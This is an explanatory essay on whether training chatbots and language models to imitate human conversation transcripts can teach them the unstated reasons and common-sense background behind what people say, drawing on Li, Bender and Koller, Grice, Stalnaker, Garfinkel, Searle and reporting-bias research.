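# Why learning to imitate human conversation may not teach a machine the reasons behind what people say

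## Learning to converse by copying transcripts

A conversational system, or chatbot, is a program that takes in what a person writes and writes something back. Since about 2015, engineers have usually built one by showing a neural network a very large number of recorded exchanges and adjusting it until it gives high probability to the replies that people actually gave. Researchers call this imitation learning because the system learns to reproduce what people did. The recorded exchanges are transcripts, which contain the speakers' words but not their thoughts or surroundings. Jiwei Li, a computer scientist who built several such systems for his Stanford dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), saw this as a weakness because transcripts leave out why people said what they did.

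ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and applied a hand-written rule to turn the sentence into a reply. When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase or something from earlier in the dialogue. Later systems searched old conversations for one similar to the current one and copied the reply. Li recounts that rule-based systems need more and more rules as they grow, and that systems that copy whole replies cope badly with the variety of what people say. In 2011 Alan Ritter and colleagues treated a reply as a translation of the message, using the statistical translation software of the day. Their system could learn that "sick" in a message goes with "get better" in the reply, but it tended to fail when the reply depended on the meaning of the whole sentence. Researchers later returned to the translation idea using neural networks, with much better results.

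### How the model reads a message and writes a reply

The network is a sequence-to-sequence model, which takes in one string of words and produces another. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used this kind of model to translate English into French. The model has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. Each is a recurrent network, which works through a text word by word and keeps a running summary.

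To process the message "is it working now", the program first looks up each word in a table that gives it a list of numbers. Words with similar meanings end up with similar lists. The encoder combines the numbers for "is" with its running summary, which starts blank, to get a new summary, then does the same with each remaining word. Most networks of that period were long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, which have learned gates that set how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new word to add. When the encoder reaches the symbol that marks the end of the message, it passes its summary to the decoder, which gets nothing else in the basic design. In the translation model of Sutskever and colleagues, the summary contained 8,000 numbers regardless of the sentence's length.

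The decoder starts from the summary and computes a score for every word in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a word, say "yes", and feeds it back into the decoder, which updates its summary and scores the whole vocabulary again. This repeats until the program picks the end symbol. Greedy search picks the most probable word every time. Beam search instead keeps several unfinished replies, extends each of them and discards all but the few most probable, so a reply that starts with a less probable word can still be chosen if the words after it are probable enough.

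Later designs gave the decoder access to each word of the message instead of only one summary. This mechanism, called attention, is central to the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Attention made the models far more capable but did not change the training objective.

### The objective, with a small example

Write H for the dialogue so far and R for the reply that a person gave. The reply consists of the words y₁, y₂ and so on, with the end symbol counted as the last of them. The model gives the reply the probability

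P(R | H) = ∏ P(yᵢ | y<ᵢ, H)

where y<ᵢ stands for all the words of the reply before the i-th, and ∏ means that one multiplies over all the positions. So the probability of the reply is the probability of its first word given the dialogue, times the probability of its second word given the dialogue and the first word, and so on to the end symbol. Training changes the network's internal settings, its parameters, to make this product as large as possible over the whole collection of transcripts. Since products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, programmers take the logarithm of each factor, add them up and reverse the sign. The result is a loss, which training makes small.

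Suppose one person in the transcript asks "is it working now" and the other answers "yes thanks". An untrained model would spread its probability over thousands of words. A half-trained one might give "yes" a probability of 0.5, "thanks" after "yes" a probability of 0.2, and the end symbol after that 0.8, so the whole reply has a probability of 0.08. The losses are the negative natural logarithms of the three probabilities: 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22. They total about 2.5, mostly from "thanks". The training procedure calculates how each parameter affects the total and adjusts them all slightly to lower it. If many such adjustments raise the probabilities to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, the probability of the whole reply rises to 0.216 and the total loss falls to about 1.5.

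Only the probability of the recorded word enters this sum. If the half-trained model had put 0.3 on "yep", an equally good answer, it would have received no credit for it. The formula also has no term for whatever made the person say yes, such as the screen in front of them or a wish to get off the line.

Researchers usually report the loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model's predictions of the next word are as uncertain as a random pick from eight equally likely words. In the example, perplexity falls from about 2.3 to 1.7.

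### Vinyals and Le's chatbot

The founding case is *A Neural Conversational Model*, by the Google researchers Vinyals and Le (2015). They trained the translation model on messages and replies instead of English and French sentences. Other groups were training recurrent networks on Twitter-style chats at about the same time, but later researchers keep returning to this system.

Vinyals and Le trained their model twice, on very different material. One dataset held 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of transcripts from a company's computer helpdesk. A typical session ran to 400 words, and the transcripts clearly marked who was speaking. The other was a collection of film subtitles, with 923 million tokens in its training set. Subtitles do not mark who is speaking, so Vinyals and Le assumed that each line answered the one before it, which was often false.

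Vinyals and Le compared their neural model with n-gram models, an older technique that estimates the next word by counting what followed the last few words in the training text. On the helpdesk data, the neural model reached a perplexity of 8 and the n-gram model 18. On the subtitles, they reached 17 and 28. In the helpdesk sessions, the neural model therefore gave the recorded word a probability of about 12 per cent, on a geometric average, while the n-gram model gave it under 6 per cent. This is a large improvement in predicting the next word but only indirect evidence about conversation, and Vinyals and Le called measuring conversational quality an open problem.

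In one sample helpdesk conversation, a user could not reach the company's private network. The model asked which operating system the user had, what the error message was, and whether the user was at home or at work. It then sent the user to a web page to log in, and the page contained information about network access. The user said the connection worked. Nobody had given the subtitle model any facts about animals, but it answered that a cat has a tail and cannot fly. It also said that a spider has three legs.

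Critics have often quoted an exchange in which the subtitle model said it was a lawyer when asked its job, then a doctor when asked what it did. Neither answer is a fault by the standard of the training objective, because films are full of lawyers and doctors, and both are probable replies to a question about work. The training examples also paired each line with only the line before it, so nothing in them tied one answer to the next. Li similarly attributes the inconsistency to the system selecting replies by likelihood, which alone does not keep a speaker consistent.

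Vinyals and Le also had four people compare the model's answers to 200 questions with those of CleverBot, a popular chatbot that they describe as rule-based. At least three of the four preferred the neural model on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60, and the rest were ties or disagreements. CleverBot was a weak opponent, and when asked whether a cat can fly, it replied by asking for the name of the user's husband. The judges also rated each answer separately, so the test could not detect contradictions between answers. The result still shows that a system with no rules about conversation could produce acceptable replies, even to questions that were not in its training data. Such models were soon criticized for drifting into dull replies like "I don't know", and Vinyals and Le themselves objected that people are not trying to predict the next line when they talk.

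### Why this is imitation

The term "imitation learning" comes from robotics and control. In 1988 the early self-driving system ALVINN learned to steer by copying a human driver. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the standard definition of the simplest method, behaviour cloning. Developers collect pairs of a situation and the action an expert took in it, then train the learner to give those actions high probability. Nobody tells the learner what the expert was trying to achieve or scores the results.

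A language model fits this definition. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word. In their example, the text reads "The color of the sky", the first action is "is" and the second is "blue". If the situation is the dialogue plus the words already written, the formula for behaviour cloning becomes the one above. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) describe language models the same way in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Li himself calls predicting the next utterance imitation learning.

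The comparison also points to a known defect. During training, the decoder always continues from words a person wrote, even where it would have chosen others, but in use it continues from its own. One odd word puts it in a situation unlike any in the record, where further odd words become more likely. Sun and van der Schaar restate a 2011 theorem by Stéphane Ross and colleagues that bounds the resulting mistakes. If the learner errs at a rate ε in situations like the recorded ones, the bound over T steps grows as T²ε. If the expert could also show what to do in the situations the learner gets itself into, the bound would grow only as Tε. Ignoring a constant, the bounds for a twenty-word reply with a 1 per cent error rate are 4 and 0.2 mistakes respectively. These are worst cases, and real systems usually do better. But a film script doesn't show what a character would have said after a line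 she never spoke, so it can't provide the guidance that the smaller bound requires.

Besides cloning, imitation includes a family of methods called inverse reinforcement learning, which try to infer from demonstrations what the demonstrator was being rewarded for and then train the learner to pursue it. Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned language models this way and got equal or better results on their tasks, with more varied output. However, next-word prediction is simpler and easier to scale, and it has remained the main method.

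### What today's assistants add

Current assistants go through several kinds of training, and the description above fits some of them much better than others.

In pretraining, the first stage, a large language model learns to imitate text in general by predicting the next word in documents including web pages, scientific papers, computer code, and some conversation. The objective is the same product of probabilities, but H now stands for whatever came earlier in the document. The biggest change is the amount of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese model with downloadable weights, puts it at more than 32 trillion tokens, roughly 35,000 times the subtitle data of 2015.

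A model at this stage continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Developers use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to answer, training it to reproduce good replies to a set of prompts. This is still imitation, but of chosen examples, which need not come from people. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), an assistant built to run on a user's own device, was fine-tuned on a mixture of human and machine-generated examples. The main training data can also include machine-written text. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the sources for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. It is therefore already somewhat out of date to describe even the imitative part of training as copying human transcripts.

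*Select and Improve* (2026) compares the objectives of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning maximises the log-probability of the recorded reply. In reinforcement learning, the data contain prompts but no replies. The model writes its own replies, a reward function scores each one 1 or 0, and training maximises the average score. If 30 of a model's 100 attempts at a mathematics problem are correct, its average reward is 0.3, and training raises the probability of the kind of attempt that succeeded, whether or not any person ever solved the problem that way. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction between learning from an expert's answers and learning from the model's own.

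A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, but not in ordinary conversation, so developers commonly use human preferences there. People compare two replies and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give the preferred reply a higher score. In the usual formula, a reply with a 2-point lead has a probability of about 88 per cent of being preferred. Human judgment still shapes the outcome, but people now grade replies instead of supplying the ones to copy.

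The training stages depend on each other. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports that a search agent needed some fine-tuning on examples before its output was well-formed enough to grade. When developers train on human preferences, they usually penalize the model for straying far from its earlier version, so what it learned by imitation continues to constrain it. Imitation can also be the final stage. For DeepSeek-V4, the developers trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. They then trained one final model to match the specialists' word probabilities on text that it had written itself. This method, called on-policy distillation, avoids the defect that Ross and colleagues described, because a machine teacher, unlike a person in a transcript,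 can give its next word after any sentence.

An argument about pure imitation therefore applies fully to the chatbot of 2015 and to a model that has only been pretrained on human text. It applies only partly to a present-day assistant, and how much is hard to quantify. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of an openly published model's development. The initial training of the 32-billion-parameter version, all of it next-word prediction, took about 47 days. Everything afterwards, including supervised fine-tuning, took about 9, so imitation accounted for most of the training time. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, finds that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computation while the model is answering, and less from making models larger.

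## The argument that copying leaves out the reasons

Li argues against imitation in a few paragraphs at the end of his dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse*, among the problems he had not solved. Stanford's catalogue dates the thesis to 2017, although Li put it online only in January 2020, so the "current" systems he criticizes are the sequence-to-sequence models of the mid-2010s. In several earlier chapters, he trains conversational systems on something besides transcripts, including rewards, a teacher's feedback and the answers to questions the system asks.

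### The missing setting and the missing common sense

The background of a conversation affects what people say. In Li's account, this background includes the room they are in (a cafeteria, a theatre), whether their country is at war, who they are, and what they think of each other, such as whether one considers the other honest. Li sees two obstacles to teaching it to a machine.

One problem is that the large datasets, which come from Twitter, Reddit and film scripts, seldom describe the setting in any detail or give much information about the speakers. Li had already tried to supply some of the missing information about speakers. He gave each speaker in his training data a list of numbers learned from that person's lines, and the decoder used this list along with the message to compose a reply. On Twitter conversations and television scripts, this improved perplexity by up to 12 per cent,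 and human judges found the replies more consistent. Still, Li concludes that even thousands of a user's tweets are far from enough to know the person.

The other obstacle is that getting from a setting to what people say in it takes a great deal of common sense, which speakers hardly ever put into words because they take it for granted. Even with a full record of the setting, including the location and both speakers' biographies, a model could still have no statement of why the conversation went as it did. Li concludes that "without knowing why", purely imitating the people in the training set is "not an optimal way to understand human communications".

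Better recordings could supply the missing settings, and Li suggests giving systems visual information, which would narrow down what a conversation is likely to be about. Better recordings would help less with the missing common sense, because an audio recording from the cafeteria would contain no more of it than a film script does. A camera might capture some if it ran long enough to film students revising before their exams.

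### The exam and the party

Li's example comes just before this passage in *Teaching Machines to Converse*. One person, A, asks "are you going to the party?" and the other, B, answers "Sorry, I have an exam tomorrow." Any competent listener takes this as a no, although B hasn't said no. Li spells out the reasoning as a chain:

having an exam tomorrow → having to prepare for it → being occupied → not being able to attend the party

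Each arrow stands for a piece of everyday knowledge that isn't in the transcript: exams require preparation, preparation takes up the evening before, and a person who is busy in one place can't be at a party in another. Each also has exceptions. A could answer "but you've been revising for weeks" to dispute that B still has to prepare, or "just come for an hour" to dispute that being busy rules out the party. As Li points out, the rest of the conversation should build on the fact that B isn't going, so a chatbot in A's place needs to grasp it. The chatbot could sensibly reply "good luck", but not "see you there".

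The chain explains why B isn't going, but not how A knows that a remark about an exam answers a question about a party. In the 1970s, the philosopher John Searle analysed a nearly identical exchange, in which a friend responds to a suggestion of going to the movies by mentioning an exam. He needed ten steps, so Li's four links are a minimum. Several of Searle's steps are about the conversation itself, for instance that the friend is cooperating and means the remark to be relevant.

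In one respect the example is easier than Li makes it sound, because B's reply begins with "Sorry", which usually means a refusal when someone is answering an invitation. A model could learn this from transcripts and respond suitably without learning anything about exams. "I had an exam this morning" would be a better test, because the topic is the same but B is now probably free to come.

Li calls such reasoning "extremely hard" for the systems of his day and considers it unrealistic to label every chain by hand. Later researchers did label some. *CICERO* (Ghosal, Shen and colleagues, 2022) contains 53,105 inferences about 5,672 two-person dialogues, covering causes, subsequent events, prerequisites, motivations and emotional reactions. That is about nine per dialogue, which is useful for training but far less than the knowledge that open-ended conversation draws on, so Li still seems right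 that labelling every chain is unrealistic. He proposed a "logic deduction model" that would learn the chains automatically from a massive amount of data and use them when composing replies, but he did not build it or specify the data. A machine can learn the chains from data only if the data contains some trace of them. If Li had conversations in mind, he was assuming that the right kind of learner could recover unstated reasons from transcripts.

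### The argument in five premises

Li's remarks are brief and informal. Set out in steps, the reasoning looks like this:

1. An utterance makes sense only against a background of facts and assumptions.
2. Speakers leave most of that background unsaid.
3. A transcript therefore does not contain the reasons behind the utterances in it.
4. A learner that only matches transcripts does not acquire what they do not contain.
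5. Understanding communication requires grasping the reasons behind utterances.

Together these claims imply that a learner which only matches transcripts does not understand communication. Li concludes only that *purely* imitating is less than *optimal*. Someone could agree with him and still expect a system trained by copying to understand a good deal, perhaps after far more examples than it would otherwise need, or with odd gaps. People often draw a stronger conclusion from the same observations, that copying can never produce understanding, however much text the system sees.

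Both conclusions need premises 1 and 5 in some form, since missing reasons would be no loss if people could understand each other without them. The modest conclusion needs only weaker versions of the other premises, namely that transcripts usually omit the reasons and that a learner that copies transcripts therefore picks up the reasons less well. It also needs an unlisted premise that some other training method does better, because "not optimal" is a comparison.

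The strong conclusion requires much stricter premises, though it doesn't require a rival method. It isn't enough that speakers leave most of the background unsaid, because a machine can copy whatever they do mention somewhere. Premise 4 has to hold for every possible learner and any amount of text. Premise 5 has to treat understanding as all-or-nothing, because if understanding comes in degrees, a partial grasp of people's reasons gives partial understanding. Much depends on the definitions, as Julian Michael observed in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), a commentary on the best-known defence of the strong view.

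### The strong conclusion and its defenders

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) make that defence in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent behind it, which is whatever the speaker is trying to convey or get done. Listeners understand an utterance by working back from the words to the intent, using the conventional meaning of the words, their knowledge of the situation and their guesses about the speaker's state of mind. This is close to Li's picture of A and B. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language, such as text, cannot learn the relation between expressions and intent, even in principle.

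In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one person's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. Bender and Koller grant that it might get away with small talk. But when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can only reuse a phrase that followed similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!", because it has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut. When she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it has no useful answer. They argue that listening for longer wouldn't help, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would need to memorize infinitely many replies.

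The octopus has no link between words and the world outside language, whereas Li's chatbot lacks the knowledge that exams require preparation, which plenty of people have written down. Bender and Koller could therefore be right about the octopus even if Li's observations give no support to the strong conclusion. They also limit their claim to systems trained only to predict text, so it only partly covers present-day assistants, which go through later stages of training. They allow that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from data that specify how pieces of text are related.

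Browning and LeCun, in *AI and the limits of language* (2022), similarly hold that a system trained on words and sentences alone will never reach a human level of understanding. LeCun, a leading AI researcher, has maintained a similar view. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him telling an audience that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart".

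*Don't Copy the Teacher* (2022) is closer to Li. It recommends against imitation learning for embodied dialogue, where a system has to act in an environment as well as talk. Success in these tasks means reaching a goal, and a system can often do that through a different series of actions from the recorded one. This is a reason to prefer another training method, but it implies nothing about what copying could achieve in the limit. The paper also leaves open how far the finding applies to ordinary conversation.

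### From "not stated" to "not learnable"

The weakest step in the strong argument is the one from premise 3 to premise 4, because it uses "contain" in two senses. A transcript of A and B does not contain B's reasons in the sense that nobody states them, but premise 4 is true only if the transcripts also contain no usable evidence of those reasons. A pharmacy's sales records don't mention influenza, but someone who sees the figures for tissues and cough syrup can tell when it is going round. The strong argument therefore also has to assume that a learner trained to match transcripts cannot infer what they leave unstated.

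That assumption is doubtful for common sense. Other people say elsewhere what B leaves out: one student turns down a drink because she has to revise, and another complains of having been up all night before a test. People also ask each other why, and get answers. Bender and Koller discuss a similar case, first arguing that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, would not learn what the programs do because it never sees one run. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, short checks that state what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these, but only if its developer had built it to recognize and interpret them. That condition seems too strict. A model that has to predict the "5" in a line checking that add(2, 3) equals 5 is already practising addition,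 whether or not anyone has told it what a test is.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that a learner can recover one kind of unstated relation, entailment, from text. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is, as "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". In their model, speakers' beliefs determine what they write, but the learner sees only the sentences. The simplest version of the proof assumes that speakers choose with equal probability among the sentences they believe and stopping. Sentence x then entails sentence y exactly when someone who has just written x is as likely to write y next as to repeat x.

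Suppose a language has only three sentences, "John has no cats", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats", and speakers are equally likely to believe that he has none, one or two. Someone who says "John has two cats" believes he has two, and can next repeat the sentence, say "John has a cat" or stop, each with a probability of one third. The first two options are equally likely, so "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". Someone who says "John has a cat" may believe he has one cat or two. The probability of repeating the sentence is 43 per cent and the probability of next saying "John has two cats" is 13 per cent, so "John has a cat" does not entail "John has two cats". A learner with enough of these texts could find the entailment by counting, without being told about it or about what any speaker believed.

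Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore prove a second version for speakers who try to be informative and brief. Writing $ for the end of the text, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x, and the right side compares repeating y with stopping after y. If the two ratios are equal, y is as redundant after x as it would be after itself.

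Counting sentences soon becomes impractical. Merrill and colleagues estimate that applying the test to four-word sentences would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the training data of the 2020 model GPT-3, and that ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷. A language model might avoid the problem because it can estimate the probabilities of sentences it has never seen, but the researchers doubted that the neural models of 2022 did this accurately enough for rare sentences. A follow-up, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), tried the test on natural text and found that a reversed version detected entailment better, so natural text does carry information about entailment. The likely explanation for the reversal is that people are more redundant than the theory allows. They repeat important points, and they state a conclusion after giving the details that already imply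 it.

This shows that premise 4 doesn't follow from premise 3, but not that a learner can recover every reason. Evidence for entailments, and for the fact that exams require preparation, can build up over millions of conversations because these are more or less the same for every speaker. But B's motive is B's own, and the transcript would be identical whether B was telling the truth or disliked the host and was using the exam as an excuse.

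## The common-sense background that speakers leave unsaid

A man runs up to a bus stop, out of breath, and a woman already waiting there says "You've just missed it." A transcript would preserve her words but lose most of what makes them sensible. "It" is the number 38 bus, which pulled away a few seconds ago. That is a fact about the situation, like who is speaking, where and when. The remark also relies on the common-sense knowledge that buses run at intervals and that someone who misses one usually has to wait for the next. And the woman had some private aim in speaking. She may have wanted to save the man from watching the road for nothing, or she may have wanted company.

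These gaps need different remedies. A camera, or a record of the time and place, would identify the bus. Common sense could come from other texts or from people paid to write it down, since what holds at this bus stop holds at most others. The woman's aim is harder to learn because a camera can't record it. Somebody could ask her, but she might not say or might not quite know. They could also watch whether she keeps talking once the man has sat down.

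Examples like this make it fairly safe to accept premise 1 of Li's argument, that an utterance makes sense only against a background. Premise 2, that speakers leave most of that background unsaid, needs more care, because the argument works only if people leave out the same things nearly every time. If they left things out at random, one speaker would mention what another skipped, and a large enough collection of transcripts would contain the missing background.

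### Why people don't state the obvious

Philosophers and linguists usually start from the explanation in Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He saw conversation as a cooperative activity in which each person expects the others to contribute what the exchange requires at that point. He broke this down into maxims, among them to be truthful, relevant and clear. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Grice compares this with helping someone mend a car. If the mechanic needs four screws, the helper should hand over four, not two or six.

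By this standard, a student who turns down a party by mentioning an exam has said as much as the listener needs. The listener already knows that exams require preparation, so saying it would add nothing. Almost any speaker can assume that almost any listener knows this, so speakers systematically leave it out, and another million conversations about exams would mostly omit it too.

Grice had doubts about the second half of the maxim. He thought that saying too much might only waste time, and that the requirement to be relevant might already rule it out. But he also saw that it could mislead, because listeners may assume that the extra information has a point. In one of his examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. Hardly anyone would think to mention the second fact, so the listener looks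 for a reason, perhaps that the friend is someone who would be tempted by the money. Often the extra information merely sounds odd. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025), which tests small language models on such violations, includes a speaker who names his favourite fruit as "Watermelon which is a fruit."

In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how people react when someone states the obvious. They gave 575 people in the United States short dialogues to read. In one, a person tells a friend that Anahita thanked her boss, and participants rated how likely Anahita is to mean it when she thanks her boss. When the speaker added, "And hey, guess what, she meant it!", the ratings tended to go down, as if readers had concluded that Anahita is usually insincere. The effect was stronger when the conclusion was unflattering to the person being discussed.

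When the speaker added only "She meant it", without the emphasis, the ratings tended to go up. An earlier experiment had found that plain statements of the obvious also lowered the ratings, but Chi and colleagues suspect that its longer background stories, which mentioned what was typical, had prompted readers to think that way. On their evidence, people can state the obvious flatly without misleading anyone, much as Grice suspected. The maxim therefore describes a strong tendency with many exceptions, which is enough to support the claim that speakers leave *most* of the background unsaid, but not that they never state it.

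### Common ground

What counts as obvious depends on the listener. A student would have to explain more to a small child who had never heard of exams. The usual term for what speakers can rely on is common ground, meaning what the people in a conversation all take one another to accept.

Speakers leave out what they take to be shared, and a fact isn't shared in this sense just because each person knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* gives an example in which Betty emails Fred to say she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows, so Fred would have to tell Barney the news before asking "Shall we meet her at the station?" If Betty had written to them jointly, her visit would be common ground, and Fred could ask the question without any introduction.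 So two people may need to say more or less to each other even when the facts each of them knows are the same.

*Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) gives a precise account of this shared background. In the simplest case, a proposition is common ground when everyone in the conversation believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. To presuppose something is to take it for granted as part of the common ground, or at least to act as if one does. In Stalnaker's example, two Californians are sitting in a room when the lights go out. Each can see that the other has noticed, so the power cut immediately becomes common ground. If they also share the belief that the clocks stop when the lights go out, it becomes common ground that the clocks have stopped. Because neither has spoken, a transcript would record none of this.

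Nobody can check an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. According to the entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the first four layers alone come to 30 propositions for two people and over 11,000 for a party of ten. A more realistic account, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, is that people rely on a shared basis, such as an agreement they made or an event they both witnessed. The entry distinguishes two sorts of common ground by their basis. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same group, such as speakers of English or paediatricians, while personal common ground comes from experiences that particular people have had together. A system that reads enough text could pick up much of the communal sort, since millions of people share it and write with it in mind. But a transcript of two friends talking contains only as much of their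 personal common ground as they happen to bring up.

People also misjudge what knowledge they share, and then they have to talk about it. In 1991, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how speakers and listeners work together to establish that they have understood each other, which they called grounding. In one recorded exchange, a man named Roger hesitates and asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "Have a car?" and answers no only after he says "Yeah". Listeners say "uh-huh" when they understand and "What?" or "Whose husband?" when they don't, and both people carry on once they have understood each other well enough for their purpose.

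These repairs are useful to a machine that learns from transcripts, since they put into words part of the background that a speaker had wrongly taken for granted. But they are a biased sample, because assumptions that everybody shares almost never cause a misunderstanding and so almost never need repair.

Speakers also reveal a good deal of background through presupposition, without making it the point of what they say. In Stalnaker's example, Alice says that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Even if Bob, her listener, didn't know she had a sister, he will normally accept it and carry on. Alice hasn't asserted that she has a sister, but anyone who reads the sentence can tell.

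### Garfinkel's second column and Searle's Background

If the problem with transcripts is that they lack the background, an obvious remedy is to add it. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had his students try this and describes the results in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). They reported an ordinary conversation by writing what the parties said on the left of the page and what they understood each other to be talking about on the right. In one report, a husband tells his wife that Dana managed to put a penny in a parking meter without being picked up. On the right, the student explains that Dana is their four-year-old son, that his father was bringing him home from nursery school, and that until then Dana had always needed lifting to reach the slot. The wife replies by asking whether her husband took him to the record store. To make sense of her question, the student has to add that putting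 money in a meter means they had stopped somewhere.

The students filled in the left side quickly and found the right side much harder. Many asked how much they should write. Garfinkel kept demanding more accuracy and clarity, and finally told them to assume that he would know only what he could read literally on the page. They then gave up and said the task was impossible. Garfinkel attributed this to the task itself rather than a lack of time, because each explanation they wrote relied on further things they had not explained, so writing more kept adding to what was missing. He concluded that the couple shared a way of interpreting what they said to each other, more than a stock of unstated facts.

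The teacher in this classroom exercise could raise the standard whenever he liked, and no explanation will satisfy a reader who refuses to supply anything for himself. The exercise is therefore good evidence that nobody can write down all the background. It is much weaker evidence that a learner needs a complete version, because a few lines of the right-hand column let a stranger follow the conversation about Dana, and the wife never needed a complete version either.

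John Searle gave a philosophical account of why the list of unstated assumptions has no end. He claimed that even the literal meaning of a sentence determines what would make it true, or what would count as obeying it, only against a background of assumptions and practices that are not part of that meaning. His best-known example is the verb "cut". Someone told to cut the grass who stabs it with a knife has not done as he was told, and neither has someone told to cut a cake who runs a lawnmower over it. The word isn't ambiguous, and both people took it literally, but they lacked a sense of how people normally cut each thing. A rule such as "use a mower for grass" doesn't settle the matter, because on a farm that sells turf the same order could mean slicing the grass into strips.

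Any such rule is another sentence, which needs its own background. Searle concluded that the background must ultimately consist of practical abilities and habits rather than statements. Beyer, in *Meaning, Context, and Background*, calls this a radical version of the view that meaning depends on context. But Li's premise 1 requires only that listeners need background knowledge to see why a remark about an exam answers a question about a party. That could be true even if the sentence about the exam had a definite literal meaning on its own.

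If Searle is right, annotators could go on writing inferences beside each utterance forever, as Garfinkel's students found, and still miss the most basic part of the background, because it was never a set of sentences. It would be impossible to supply the whole background as text, but a machine might still learn it from text. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters until it responds to words in roughly the way people do, which is closer to acquiring a habit than to memorizing a list of statements. People's habits with cakes and lawns affect what they write. They complain about mowers that won't start and ask for a clean knife for the cake. Some of the know-how, such as how hard to press through royal icing, probably leaves too faint a trace in text for any reader to acquire. How much of the Background is like that is an empirical question, which can't be settled by Searle's regress.

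### How often people write something and how often it is true

Because people systematically leave things unsaid, how often something is mentioned in text doesn't match how often it happens. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this mismatch reporting bias in their 2013 paper, *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. Many programs of the time collected general knowledge by counting, on the assumption that the more often a claim appears in text, the more likely it is to be true. Gordon and Van Durme checked this assumption against about a trillion words from the web. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times, although a person breathes about 20,000 times a day. "Was late" was used of people about 15 times as often as "was on time".

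As a rough formula, the number of times that text mentions a kind of event is proportional to

(how often it happens) × (how likely someone is to write about it when it does)

A program that counts words measures only the product of the two factors. Their figures for vehicle crashes show roughly how much the second factor can vary. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Vehicle | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions in the web text | Mentions per crash |
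|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The comparison is loose because the web pages also discuss crashes from other years and countries, and fictional ones in films. Even so, a plane crash got roughly 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. Someone who learned about travel only from word counts would conclude that planes crash more often than motorcycles.

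Gordon and Van Durme trace reporting bias partly to Grice's maxim and partly to people's preference for writing about what interests them. The two sometimes conflict. People mention brown hair, even though it is common, because they care what others look like, and they rarely mention an unusual scratch on someone's arm because it doesn't matter. Gordon and Van Durme warn that, in the worst case, reporting bias might set an upper limit on how much human knowledge a machine can learn from text.

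### Do larger models overcome it?

Early neural language models only partly escaped the problem, even though they do more than count words. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) compared the real frequencies of human actions with the scores that three models gave them. On a measure of mismatch where zero is perfect, raw word counts scored 2.94 and the models did worse, scoring between 3.08 and 3.77. The models were more accurate than the counts on some trivial actions that people seldom write about, such as blinking and eating, but they exaggerated rare and dramatic events even more than the web does. One model, asked to continue a story in which a man turns on a tap, wrote that his blood sprayed everywhere. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found a similar pattern for the colours of objects, with small models on average further from the truth than the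 text itself.

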